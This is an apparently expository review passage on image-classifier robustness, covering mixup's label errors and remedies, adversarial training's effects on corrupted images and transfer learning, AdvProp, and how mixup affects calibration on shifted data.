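Mixup's label for an even blend of $x=-1$ and $x=1$ is too high by 1, and errors like this flattened the fitted parabola in the earlier example. The error is largest for even blends of distant examples. It is never negative here, so it does not average out over many blends as random noise would.

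With class labels, the error depends on the blend's true class. If the blend belongs to a third class, the mixed label is entirely wrong. If it clearly belongs to one of the two classes being mixed, the label wrongly gives some weight to the other. If both examples and the blend belong to the same class, there is no error.

To explain why the damage comes late, Liu and colleagues analysed a regression model in which the features of each input are fixed and gradient descent learns only the weights on them. One can split the weights into independent directions, each with a strength $\mu$ that measures how much the blended inputs vary along it. Starting from zero, with learning rate $\eta$, the distance of a weight from its ideal value $\theta^*$ after time $t$ is

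$$\theta_t-\theta^*=-\theta^*e^{-\eta\mu t}+\theta^{\text{noise}}\left(1-e^{-\eta\mu t}\right)$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the weight that best fits the true labels of the blends, and $\theta^{\text{noise}}$ is the extra weight from fitting the errors $Z$. The first term shrinks as the model learns the true pattern, and the second grows as it learns the noise.

Within any one direction, the model learns the pattern and the noise at the same speed. It learns the pattern before the noise only if the pattern lies mainly in strong directions and the noise in weak ones. Suppose that $\eta=1$, that a direction of strength 1 has $\theta^*=1$ and no noise, and that a direction of strength 0.01 has $\theta^*=0$ and $\theta^{\text{noise}}=1$. The total squared error of the weights falls from 1 at the start to 0.002 at $t=5$, when the model has learned the pattern but hardly any of the noise. By $t=500$ the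 error is back up to 0.99 because the model has learned the noise too.

Liu and colleagues proved an upper limit on the test error that contains one falling and one rising term of this kind. This limit allows a U-shaped error curve but does not guarantee one. The proof also covers only regression with fixed features, whereas their main experiments use classifiers that learn their features. It assumes more blends than parameters, which is realistic, since CIFAR-10 has 2.5 billion ordered pairs of training images and a ResNet-50 has fewer than 30 million parameters.

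A small experiment matched the assumptions more closely. A network with 100 fixed hidden units was trained on 20 examples labelled by another network. The test loss under mixup fell and then rose, while the loss under ERM levelled off at a higher value. When every blend weighted its two examples equally, which makes the noise largest, the mixup loss began rising earlier.

### Stopping mixup early

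If the late phase of mixup mostly fits noise, switching to ERM partway through training should prevent the decline. It did on CIFAR-10 and SVHN when Liu and colleagues chose a suitable epoch for the switch. Switching too early lost some of mixup's benefit, while some of the damage remained if the switch came too late. After the switch, the gradient with respect to the weights immediately dropped almost to zero, so the network had already fitted the original images and the later mixup updates had only fitted blends.

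This makes early stopping an easy and well-supported remedy, but it does not prove that label noise is the cause, because Zou and colleagues' rare-feature account also implies that mixup can stop early. Adding the loss on unmixed images to the mixup loss was less effective. Giving the mixup loss a weight of 0.1 delayed the decline but did not prevent it, and a weight of 2 gave nearly the same result as ordinary mixup.

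### Learning the mixing weights

Guo and colleagues designed AdaMixUp to avoid collisions by choosing the mixing weights separately for each pair. One network takes two images and outputs a range of weights. A second network learns to tell blends from real images, and training pushes the first towards ranges whose blends the second can identify. AdaMixUp had the lowest error on all eight data sets in the table above.

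However, avoiding collisions may not be the main reason AdaMixUp improves on mixup. Without the network that recognises blends, the error on CIFAR-10 was 3.83%, so more than half of the improvement remained. AdaMixUp also trains on unmixed images, which may explain some of the remaining improvement. But on CIFAR-100, removing the network raised the error from 20.97% to 24.75%, well above ordinary mixup's 21.14%.

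Surprisingly, AdaMixUp made almost only even blends on seven of the eight data sets, where the average range of weights began between 0.48 and 0.52 and was at most 0.035 wide. Even blends have the noisiest labels in the $x^2$ example, but they are probably the easiest to tell from real photographs.

### Mixing only similar examples

Since the label error grows with distance, another option is to give distant pairs less weight in the loss, as Baena and colleagues' Local Mixup does. On two interlocking spirals in the plane, Local Mixup had a clearly lower error than mixup, which did better than ERM.

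Local Mixup's gains on images were small. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over 100 runs, the error was 4.98% with ERM, 4.13% with mixup and 4.03% with Local Mixup. On Fashion-MNIST, the errors were 6.20%, 6.36% and 5.97% respectively. Baena and colleagues chose the strength of the weighting by test error, which biases the results in favour of their method. Excluding distant pairs never beat mixup, and sometimes did not even beat ERM. This agrees with the original ablation, in which mixing only near neighbours lost most of the benefit. On images, the benefit of mixing distant pairs seems to outweigh the harm from their wrong labels.

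Wrong labels are a more obvious risk in regression, because the label is a quantity and the blended input has its own true value. *C-Mixup* (2022) warns that mixing can produce arbitrarily incorrect labels, and proposes drawing pairs with similar labels more often. This gave better predictions than ordinary mixup or choosing pairs by the similarity of their inputs. But similar labels do not guarantee that the blended label is correct. In the $x^2$ example, $-1$ and $1$ have identical labels, so the method would favour that pair even though the blended label at their midpoint is wrong by 1.

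Similarity matters even more when labels state what an image is not. These complementary labels are cheaper to collect because ruling out one class takes less expertise than finding the right one. Mai and Lin (2025) show in *Intra-Cluster Mixup* why mixup fails on them. Blending a cat labelled "not a dog" with a dog labelled "not a cat" produces an image that contains only a cat and a dog, but its label counts against both classes. On CIFAR-10, 15.8% of the mixed labels contained such an error, and using the true labels to remove these errors raised accuracy by 7 points.

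True labels are not available in real use, so Mai and Lin group the images by features from a network trained without labels, then mix only within each group. This lowered the share of wrong labels on MNIST from 16.2% to 0.95% and raised accuracy by 13 to 20 points over ordinary mixup, depending on the learning algorithm. The reduction in wrong labels was smaller on CIFAR-10, where groups match the true classes less well.

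### Mixing hidden layers

A network can also rearrange the data before mixing. In the three-point example, a hidden unit that computes $|x-1|$ moves both A examples to 1 and the B example to 0. Every blend of the two A examples then stays at 1, which removes the conflict.

*Manifold Mixup* (Verma, Lamb and colleagues, 2018) lets networks learn representations in which mixed labels make sense. For each batch, the method picks a layer at random, runs two sets of examples up to that layer, mixes their hidden values and labels, and passes the result through the remaining layers. The weight update also changes the layers before the mixing point, so they can learn such representations.

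With a ResNet-18, mixing hidden layers lowered the test error on CIFAR-10 to 2.95%, compared with 3.82% for ordinary mixup and 4.83% for ERM. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 20.3%, 22.1% and 24.0%. The advantage over ordinary mixup was smaller for a wide ResNet (2.55% compared with 2.92% on CIFAR-10). Each figure is an average of five runs, but the two methods used different mixing strengths, $\alpha=2$ for hidden layers and $\alpha=1$ for inputs.

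Verma and colleagues argue that the method works by flattening representations, so that examples of a class vary in fewer directions. They prove that a sufficiently flexible network with $d$ classes and a hidden layer of $m$ units can fit all the mixed labels exactly with a linear output, and that each class then occupies a subspace of $m-d+1$ dimensions. With ten classes, each class collapses to a single point if the layer has nine units, but can still vary in 503 directions if it has 512. The theorem therefore implies very little flattening in a wide layer, contrary to their conclusion that most directions become empty.

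Their measurements on MNIST support the claim better. For each class, they computed the singular values of the first hidden layer, which measure the spread of the examples in each direction.

| Training | Largest singular value | Sum of the others |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 51.7 | 78.7 |
| Dropout | 28.8 | 77.5 |
| Mixup on inputs | 33.5 | 66.9 |
| Mixup on a hidden layer | 31.7 | 41.0 |

Mixing a hidden layer nearly halved the spread outside the main direction. Part of this drop is an overall shrinkage of the hidden values, since the largest singular value also fell. The ratio of the spread to the largest singular value fell only from 1.5 to 1.3. With ordinary mixup it rose to 2.0, so the two kinds of mixing seem to shape representations differently.

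### Relabelling the blends

One can also keep the bad blends and correct their labels. Sohn and colleagues estimate how the inputs of each class are distributed, and label a blend by how probable it is under each class. In the three-point example, a blend at $x=1$ would then get a label close to B. Sohn and colleagues report better accuracy and robustness on many small tabular datasets, where such estimates are feasible. In *Nonlinear Mixup*, Guo (2020) trains a sentence classifier that learns the mixed label from the mixed input, and reports a significant improvement over mixup.

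Collisions are hard to spot in text because mixup blends the numerical representations of sentences, which people cannot read. In *inversedMixup*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn these blends back into sentences. They left the model unchanged and trained a small adaptor to convert each blend into input the model can take. Their data included questions sorted by the type of answer they ask for. They evenly blended a question about what the Milky Way is, which asks for a description, with one about the year Mercury was discovered, which asks for a number. The result was a question about the name of a planet, which asks for a third type of answer. They found such collisions at all mixing weights, though less often when one sentence dominated the blend.

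The decoding may exaggerate the problem. A language model tends to produce fluent questions, which usually have a single type, so even an ambiguous blend will look like it clearly belongs to one class.

Kong and colleagues then used the language model to label each decoded sentence, and trained the classifier on the decoded and real sentences together. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs.

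| Data | No mixing | Mixup | Decoded and relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo, one example per class | 47.7 | 51.6 | 54.9 |
| TREC, one example per class | 36.8 | 37.7 | 41.6 |
| AG News, one example per class | 70.1 | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| Yahoo, all examples | 69.1 | 67.9 | 70.3 |
| TREC, all examples | 96.0 | 95.7 | 96.5 |
| AG News, all examples | 90.0 | 89.0 | 89.7 |

With all the training examples, ordinary mixup lowered accuracy slightly on all three data sets, and relabelling recovered the lost accuracy on two of them. With one, five or ten examples per class, the method was significantly better than mixup in five of nine comparisons. The method also draws on the knowledge of an 8-billion-parameter language model, which writes and labels the new sentences, so the gains are not due to better labels alone.

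## Adversarially trained networks on corrupted images and new tasks

A photograph taken in fog differs from a clear one by much more than 8/255 per pixel, so it lies well outside the small balls around the training images in which adversarial training constrains a network. If adversarial training helps on such images, the benefit must come from what the network learned while resisting much smaller changes.

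### Random noise and unfamiliar attacks

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods under random noise and under adversarial attack, using 229 models. Its score for random noise is the probability that a correctly classified image stays correctly classified when every pixel value changes by a random amount within a set radius. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a noise radius of 0.12, the score was 47.1% with ERM, 70.5% after training on uniform noise and 94.9% after PGD training. The paper concludes that adversarial training generally improves resistance to random noise "for free".

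That conclusion is too generous, because the score leaves out images that the network gets wrong without noise. PGD training lowered clean accuracy from 94.9% to 83.8%. Multiplying each score by clean accuracy gives the share of all test images that the network gets right both with and without noise, in percent:

| Training | Noise radius 0.03 | Noise radius 0.08 | Noise radius 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
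| ERM | 92.6 | 72.3 | 44.6 |
| Uniform noise | 93.3 | 85.6 | 66.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 92.8 | 89.8 | 79.6 |
| PGD | 83.5 | 82.1 | 79.5 |

By this measure, PGD training performs worst at 0.03, about the radius of the attack, and only matches Gaussian noise training at four times that radius. It does better when the test noise is Gaussian, scoring 76.7% at the 0.12 setting compared with 65.8% for Gaussian noise training.

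The benefit of adversarial training probably extends so far because random changes mostly cancel out. In the first section's linear model, which has 3,072 inputs, random changes must be about 55 times as large as worst-case changes to have the same effect. Training on random noise does not protect against worst-case changes. The network trained on uniform noise had 0.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 46.3% after PGD training.

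Adversarial training protects less well against attacks stronger than those used in training. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested fine-tuned versions of CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match photographs with captions and can classify images by comparing them with class names. The FARE method trains the model to give an attacked image nearly the same internal features as the original, while TeCoA trains it to match attacked images with the correct class names. Under a max-norm attack of radius 4/255, the FARE model's ImageNet accuracy was 35.4% if it had trained at that radius and 17.4% if it had trained at 2/255. The TeCoA model's accuracy was 42.5% and 35.7% respectively. The original CLIP scored 0%, so the models trained at 2/255 kept some robustness at twice their training radius.

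Attacks in a different norm can also reach points that training never covered. For example, a Euclidean attack of radius 2 can change four pixel values across their full range from 0 to 1, while a max-norm attack of radius 4/255 changes none by more than 0.016. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) fine-tuned 40 pretrained networks with max-norm attacks of radius 4/255 on six small data sets. It measured their accuracy on clean images, on common corruptions, and under attacks in three norms, including the Euclidean attack above. Networks that ranked high on one test tended to rank high on the others. The average rank correlation was 0.80 overall and 0.85 for the largest networks, which had 80 to 90 million parameters.

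This is only indirect evidence that robustness transfers between attack types in pretrained models. A better pretrained network may raise all five scores for reasons unrelated to adversarial training, and the benchmark doesn't include ordinary fine-tuning for comparison. Transfer is also not guaranteed. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) cites experiments in which norm-bounded training increased robustness to attacks that warp an image or exploit JPEG compression, but sometimes reduced robustness to other attacks.

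### Blur, fog and noise

Kireev and colleagues mainly studied image corruptions that occur without an attacker. They tested on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test set at five levels of severity. An ERM-trained ResNet-18 classified 74.6% of these images correctly. Max-norm adversarial training raised this to 82.7% at a radius of 1/255, but lowered it to 73.8% at the usual radius of 8/255. Earlier studies had mostly tested published robust models without adjusting the radius, which may be why many found no benefit.

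Euclidean attacks gave the same pattern. The table shows accuracy in percent for some of the corruptions.

| Corruption | ERM | Radius 0.01 | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 59.6 | 83.4 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
| Glass blur | 56.6 | 62.7 | 77.2 | 81.5 | 76.7 |
| Pixelation | 76.7 | 82.0 | 89.9 | 86.5 | 81.2 |
| JPEG compression | 79.3 | 86.0 | 90.2 | 86.7 | 81.5 |
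| Defocus blur | 83.8 | 84.5 | 87.1 | 83.7 | 78.6 |
| Brightness | 93.3 | 93.2 | 92.0 | 85.4 | 79.0 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 86.7 | 77.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| Contrast | 76.4 | 72.3 | 63.5 | 50.5 | 44.0 |
| Average of all 15 | 74.6 | 78.2 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 73.7 |

At every radius shown, adversarial training improved accuracy on images corrupted by noise, pixelation and JPEG compression but reduced it on those corrupted by fog and contrast changes. Kireev and colleagues attribute the drop in average accuracy at large radii to the loss of clean accuracy, since a network that recognises fewer clean images also recognises fewer corrupted ones. At the best radius, clean accuracy fell only from 95.1% to 93.6%. Calibration error on corrupted images also fell, from 16.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

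The corruptions are typically about ten times as large, in Euclidean distance, as the best training radius, so smoothness inside a small ball can help far outside it. But a gentler slope at the training images accounts for only part of the gain. When Kireev and colleagues trained a network with only a gradient penalty, its average accuracy was 78.3%, which closed less than half of the gap between ERM and the best adversarially trained network.

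Training only on images with Gaussian noise, at a standard deviation of 0.05, had a different weakness. The network's loss was lowest near that noise level and higher on cleaner images. In high dimensions, nearly all Gaussian noise vectors have about the same length, so the network almost never trained on smaller changes, whereas an adversarial search covers the whole ball of allowed changes. Adding noise to only half of each batch fixed most of the problem and gave 85.0% accuracy on the corruptions, though three of the 15 corruptions are types of noise.

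The gains nearly vanished on larger photographs. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy on corrupted images was 47.5% with ERM, 47.7% with max-norm training and 48.4% with Euclidean training. AugMix, which combines several ordinary image edits, reached 52.3%, or 59.3% with an added penalty for inconsistent predictions. (The next section covers mixup on the same kinds of corruption.)

Recent work on large pretrained models does not settle whether a small radius helps them, since *A Guide to Robust Generalization* used only one radius. Some of this robustness seems to come with scale alone. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models on corruptions, changes of style, overlaid patterns and other visible alterations. They measured how many of the images a model classified correctly were misclassified once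 altered. This share was 13.4 percentage points lower with a tenfold increase in model size, and 3.2 points lower with a tenfold increase in training data. Larger models also tended to have more training data, so the two figures partly measure the same thing.

Training on visibly altered images seems to transfer less well than training on tiny worst-case perturbations did for Kireev and colleagues on CIFAR-10. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on photographs overlaid with coloured geometric patterns. The networks then coped with new arrangements of the patterns but not with new colours. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) fine-tuned vision transformers on either blur or noise. Each kind of training improved performance on new images with the same kind of corruption, but it neither helped nor harmed performance on other kinds.

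### Coarse patterns, shape and texture

One explanation for the pattern of gains and losses is that adversarial training makes a network rely less on fine detail. Any image is a sum of waves, from gradual changes across the whole picture (low frequencies) to rapid changes from one pixel to the next (high frequencies). Blur, pixelation and JPEG compression remove fine detail, and noise obscures it, so these corruptions do little harm to a network that relies on coarse patterns. Fog, however, adds a smooth haze that disturbs the coarse patterns themselves.

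Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, cite earlier evidence that adversarially trained networks resist high-frequency noise much better than standard networks. The frequency account fits most of the table above, but it fits the contrast results less well, because lower contrast shrinks coarse and fine patterns by the same factor. A simpler explanation may be that low contrast makes useful differences too small for a robust network to respond to. If two classes differ by 0.02 in some group of pixels, cutting the contrast to a fifth leaves a difference of 0.004, or about 1/255. Even adversarial training at a small radius makes the network insensitive to a difference of that size.

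A related claim is that robust networks rely more on shape and less on texture. Stylized ImageNet provides a test of this because its photographs are repainted in the style of other pictures, which destroys local texture but keeps overall shapes. In Kireev and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, accuracy on these images rose from 16.6% with ERM to 18.1% with max-norm training. Training directly on stylised images gave 62.5%, so any shift towards shape at these small radii was slight.

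The best evidence for large pretrained models comes from Wang and colleagues, who used adversarial training from the start of image training rather than fine-tuning an existing CLIP model. They trained their model, ΔCLIP, on about a billion captioned web images. The table shows accuracy in percent without task-specific training. ImageNet-R contains artworks and other renditions, and ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that are unusually hard for classifiers. OpenCLIP is an ordinary CLIP model trained on a different data set from OpenAI's. The FARE and TeCoA models were trained at radius 4/255.

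| Model | ImageNet | Renditions (R) | Sketches | Hard photographs (A) | ImageNet, attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, higher resolution | 76.6 | 89.1 | 61.0 | 77.5 | 0 |
| OpenCLIP | 72.8 | 84.9 | 59.6 | 46.5 | – |
| CLIP with FARE | 70.8 | 80.2 | 56.7 | 23.7 | 35.4 |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 74.9 | 74.4 | 54.2 | 19.8 | 42.5 |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8 | 91.3 | 68.3 | 46.1 | 60.0 |

ΔCLIP did better than OpenAI's model on sketches and renditions, which have little photographic texture, and worse on photographs. We would expect this if ΔCLIP relied more on shape than on texture. But ΔCLIP is a larger model with different training data, and data alone can make a big difference. OpenCLIP, which had no adversarial training, scored almost the same as ΔCLIP on the hard photographs.

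The two fine-tuned models start from OpenAI's own CLIP, so they are a closer comparison. Both lost accuracy on every shifted data set in the table, with the largest losses on hard photographs. Wang and colleagues suspect that brief fine-tuning on ImageNet makes the models overfit to it. If so, some of the lost accuracy is due to the narrow training data rather than the attacks.

### Transfer to new tasks

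A network trained on ImageNet often serves as the starting point for another task. Fixed-feature transfer trains only a new linear classifier on top of the unchanged network, while full-network transfer continues to train all the weights. Robust networks are less accurate on ImageNet, and more accurate networks usually transfer better, so one would expect robust networks to be poor starting points.

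Salman, Ilyas and colleagues found the opposite in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020). They trained four ResNet designs at various Euclidean radii and transferred them to 12 image classification tasks. For each task they picked the best design and radius, then measured average accuracy over ten fresh runs. Here are the accuracies for five of the tasks, in percent.

| New task | Fixed features, ERM | Fixed features, robust | Full network, ERM | Full network, robust |
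|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3 | 95.5 | 97.7 | 98.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1 | 81.2 | 86.2 | 89.2 |
| Aircraft models | 38.5 | 44.2 | 86.2 | 86.3 |
| Food | 65.7 | 69.3 | 88.6 | 89.1 |
| Flowers | 91.8 | 92.1 | 97.1 | 96.9 |

With fixed features, the robust networks gained an average of 5.2 percentage points over the 12 tasks. The two CIFAR tasks accounted for more than half of this gain, and the average over the other ten was 2.7 points. With full-network transfer, the average gain was only 0.8 points. Starting from robust networks also gave better results in locating and outlining objects in photographs.

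Among six network designs trained at radius 3, those with higher clean accuracy on ImageNet tended to have higher accuracy on CIFAR-10 after transfer. This relationship was more consistent than among ERM networks. Salman and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness each help transfer, although raising one usually lowers the other. The best of the six networks reached 98.7% on CIFAR-10 but only 66.1% on ImageNet.

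The best radius was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but roughly a tenth as large for the other tasks. Salman and colleagues suggest that the best radius depends on how fine the differences between classes are. If a single pixel of brightness $\delta$ separates two classes, a network trained to ignore changes of size $\varepsilon>\delta$ cannot tell them apart. CIFAR images are 32 pixels wide, and enlarging them to ImageNet size spreads each pixel over many, which increases the Euclidean distance between images. To test this explanation, they shrank the images of all 12 tasks to 32 pixels and enlarged them again. Accuracy then varied with radius in almost the same way on every task as it did on CIFAR.

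The results of the same test are consistent with the frequency account. Enlarged CIFAR images contain no fine detail, so features that depend on fine detail are useless for them. This may be why ERM networks did so badly on these images when their features were fixed.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization*, a later paper, agrees with Salman and colleagues' finding that adversarially trained networks have the largest advantage when training on the new task changes the network least. The three best combinations of pretrained network and training loss all started from adversarially trained networks when only the final layer was trained, and again when the whole network was trained for just 5 epochs. After 50 epochs, the best combination that started from an adversarially trained network ranked ninth out of 80, and first place went to a convolutional network with ordinary pretraining on a larger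 version of ImageNet. These results do not directly test Salman and colleagues' claim about clean accuracy, because all the fine-tuning was adversarial and the ranking combined clean, attacked and corrupted images.

In theory, robustness itself can also carry over to new tasks. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) analyses simplified transformers that learn a new task from labelled examples in their input, without updating their weights. After adversarial pretraining on many tasks, these models are optimally robust on unseen tasks of the same family. Ordinary pretraining cannot achieve this, even with unlimited tasks and examples. The theorem covers only linear attention and data in which each class follows a Gaussian distribution, so it does not establish that image models behave the same way.

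### Robust and non-robust features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) propose that images contain two kinds of predictive pattern, which may explain why resistance to tiny perturbations makes a network's features more useful elsewhere. Robust features still indicate the right class after a small perturbation. Non-robust features also predict the class in ordinary images, but an attacker can easily reverse them. The many weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' classification problem, discussed earlier, are of this second kind.

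Ilyas and colleagues draw their main evidence from altered training sets. In one experiment, they changed images very slightly so that a network misclassified them, and then labelled them with the wrong class. A photograph of a dog, for example, might be labelled "cat", which looks wrong to a person. A new network trained on many such pairs nevertheless classifies ordinary, correctly labelled images better than chance, so the perturbations must contain patterns that are useful for recognising real cats. In a second experiment, they built images that kept only the features used by a robust network. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with some robustness.

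Engstrom and colleagues, whose work Salman and colleagues summarise, view adversarial training as making networks prefer features that people also use, because people do not notice the perturbations either. In support, they found that they could approximately reconstruct an image from a robust network's features, but not from an ERM network's. On this view, robust networks transfer well because features that are meaningful to people suit more tasks.

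Several later papers qualify this account:

- *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features are small parts of meaningful ones, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose. The two kinds would then be hard to separate.
- *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in general. If they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone, whatever the training method, and not just do well at the supervised task that revealed them.
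- *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples do not use non-robust features at all. They exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights, so the feature account cannot explain them.

This weakens the proposed explanation for the transfer results but doesn't refute the results themselves. Salman and colleagues also compared their robust networks with networks trained to ignore texture, which is another way to make features more like those people use. The robust networks transferred better on every task in that comparison, so a preference for shape is probably not the whole explanation. Salman and colleagues consider the cause an open question.

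### Higher clean accuracy with AdvProp

Xie and colleagues suspected that batch normalisation causes part of the loss in accuracy on clean images that comes with adversarial training. This step, used in many networks, subtracts the batch's average from each internal value and divides by the batch's spread. If a value averages 0 on clean images and 1 on attacked ones, a batch with equal numbers of each averages 0.5, which is wrong for both.

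Their method, AdvProp, keeps two sets of normalisation layers and shares all other weights. For each batch, it does the following:

1. It creates attacked copies of the images, using the second set of normalisation layers.
2. It runs the clean images through the first set and the attacked copies through the second.
3. It adds the two losses and updates the weights.

Only the first set remains at test time. The next table shows ImageNet accuracy for ResNets, where "shared normalisation" means training on clean and attacked images together with a single set of normalisation layers.

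| Network | ERM | Shared normalisation | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 73.5 | 77.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 78.3 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0 | 77.0 | 79.8 |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3 | 77.9 | 80.1 |

The same adversarial examples therefore reduced accuracy when the layers were shared and improved it when they were separate. On EfficientNet-B7, a larger and more accurate convolutional network, AdvProp raised accuracy from 84.5% to 85.2%. The gains were bigger on unusual images, from 37.7% to 44.7% on ImageNet-A and from 21.8% to 26.6% on Stylized ImageNet. These results are the clearest evidence that training on worst-case perturbations can improve ordinary generalisation.

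Separate normalisation is not always necessary. EfficientNet-B7 with shared normalisation layers also beat ERM, at 85.1%, perhaps because large networks can handle both kinds of image and the attack was weak (4 steps out of 255 per pixel). But on ImageNet-A, the shared version scored 40.4%, well below AdvProp. AdvProp also does not always raise clean accuracy. In Kireev and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, it scored 94.7% on clean images, compared with 95.1% for ERM. It avoided most of the damage from fog, scoring 88.2% compared with 77.5% for Euclidean adversarial training, but it was less accurate on noisy images.

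AdvProp also needs more computation than ERM, with about seven times as many passes through the network per update when it uses a five-step attack. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that cutting AdvProp to 15 epochs, to match the computation of ordinary training, reduced accuracy to 66.8%. It proposes ways to generate and use the adversarial examples with less computation.

It is unclear whether the gain in clean accuracy extends to today's large pretrained models. Many of them are vision transformers, which usually normalise each image separately, so attacked images cannot distort the averages for clean ones. ΔCLIP, which does not use AdvProp's second set of layers, came within two points of OpenAI's CLIP on clean ImageNet images but did not surpass it, despite being larger. A fair test would compare two models of the same size trained on the same data, one with attacks and one without.

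## Mixup networks on shifted and unfamiliar images

A classifier can misclassify an unusual image, such as a foggy photograph of a dog, or assign high confidence to an image that belongs to none of its classes, such as a house number shown to an animal classifier. Mixup usually reduces misclassification, but its effect on confidence is less consistent, and it often makes unfamiliar images harder to detect.

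### Accuracy on shifted images

Carratino and colleagues tested their ImageNet networks on several variants of the data set. With $\alpha=0.5$, a ResNet-50 scored 77.7% on the standard test images, 47.6% on ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and other corruptions, and 2.3% on the hard photographs of ImageNet-A. A low score on ImageNet-A is expected because its creators selected photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified.

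On the altered ImageNet data, Carratino and colleagues compared only versions of mixup, so these figures do not show whether mixup helped. They compared mixup with ERM on the standard ImageNet test images. Pinto, Yang and colleagues (2022) did test ERM on shifted data, in *RegMixup*. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs, for a wide ResNet on CIFAR and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. RegMixup is their modification of mixup, described below.

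| Test images | ERM | Mixup | RegMixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.14 | 97.01 | 97.46 |
| CIFAR-10-C (corrupted) | 76.60 | 81.68 | 83.13 |
| CIFAR-10.1 (new photographs) | 90.73 | 91.29 | 92.79 |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.58 | 82.60 | 83.25 |
| CIFAR-100-C (corrupted) | 52.54 | 56.99 | 59.44 |
| ImageNet | 76.60 | 77.15 | 77.68 |
| ImageNet-V2 (new photographs) | 64.53 | 64.58 | 65.66 |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 36.41 | 39.05 | 39.76 |
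| ImageNet-Sketch | 24.72 | 26.34 | 26.98 |
| ImageNet-A (hard photographs) | 2.76 | 3.29 | 5.96 |

Mixup beat ERM in every row. It removed a little over a fifth of ERM's errors on both clean images and the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C. The gain was 5.1 points on the corrupted images and only 0.9 on the clean ones because ERM makes far more errors on corrupted images. Mixup removed only 6% of the errors on the new photographs of CIFAR-10.1 and almost none on ImageNet-V2.

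Gains on artificial corruptions can therefore be a poor guide to gains on real photographs. AugMix, the combination of image edits from the previous section, is a clearer example. It scored 90.0% on CIFAR-10-C, far above RegMixup, but 91.6% on CIFAR-10.1, slightly below RegMixup. Pinto and colleagues suspect that AugMix's edits resemble the artificial corruptions.

### Rescaling under corruption

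Carratino and colleagues' test-time rescaling, which shrinks the input and sharpens the prediction, improved accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR images with 19 types of corruption at five intensities, rescaling helped only in a few settings with mild corruption, and the advantage of ordinary mixup grew as the corruption intensified. On ImageNet-C, rescaling lowered the accuracy of the $\alpha=0.5$ network from 47.6% to 47.2%. On ImageNet-A, it raised the calibration error from 31.6 to 43.2 percentage points.

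The harm to calibration probably arises because $\alpha$ sets the amount of sharpening in advance. Suppose a mixup network is 78% accurate on clean images but only 70% confident. Adding 8 points of confidence removes the mismatch. If the same network is 48% accurate and 55% confident on corrupted images, adding 8 points widens the gap from 7 points to 15.

### Calibration depends on the mixing strength

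*On Mixup Training* (Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues, 2019) was the first paper to study how mixup affects calibration. The table shows its results for a ResNet-18, with accuracy in percent and calibration error in percentage points. The mild setting is $\alpha=0.4$ on CIFAR-10 and $0.5$ on CIFAR-100.

| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 calibration error | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 calibration error |
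|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 95.12 | 2.3 | 78.28 | 4.9 |
| Mild mixup | 96.16 | 1.9 | 79.57 | 3.5 |
| Mixup, $\alpha=1$ | 96.04 | 10.0 | 79.54 | 9.1 |
| Label smoothing | 95.51 | 8.9 | 79.08 | 6.6 |

Mild mixup improved calibration a little, but mixup with $\alpha=1$ made it much worse than ERM, though accuracy was almost the same. The ERM networks were overconfident, whereas the networks trained with strong mixup were underconfident. Across the image experiments of Thulasidasan and colleagues, $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.4 gave the best calibration. When they mixed only the images and kept the label of the image with the larger share, calibration no longer improved, so the improvement depends on the softened labels.

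Overconfidence is also fairly easy to correct after training. Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a single constant, often removes much of it. *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (2023) found that mixup can be worse calibrated than ERM after both are corrected this way. A single constant can correct a network that is too confident everywhere, but not one that is underconfident on clear images and overconfident on ambiguous ones.

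Temperature scaling does not always remove mixup's advantage, though. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023) compared mixup with ERM on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN with noisy labels. Temperature scaling barely changed the mixup networks and could not make the ERM networks as well calibrated. The ERM networks may have memorised wrong labels, which would make them confident on the wrong images as well as too confident overall.

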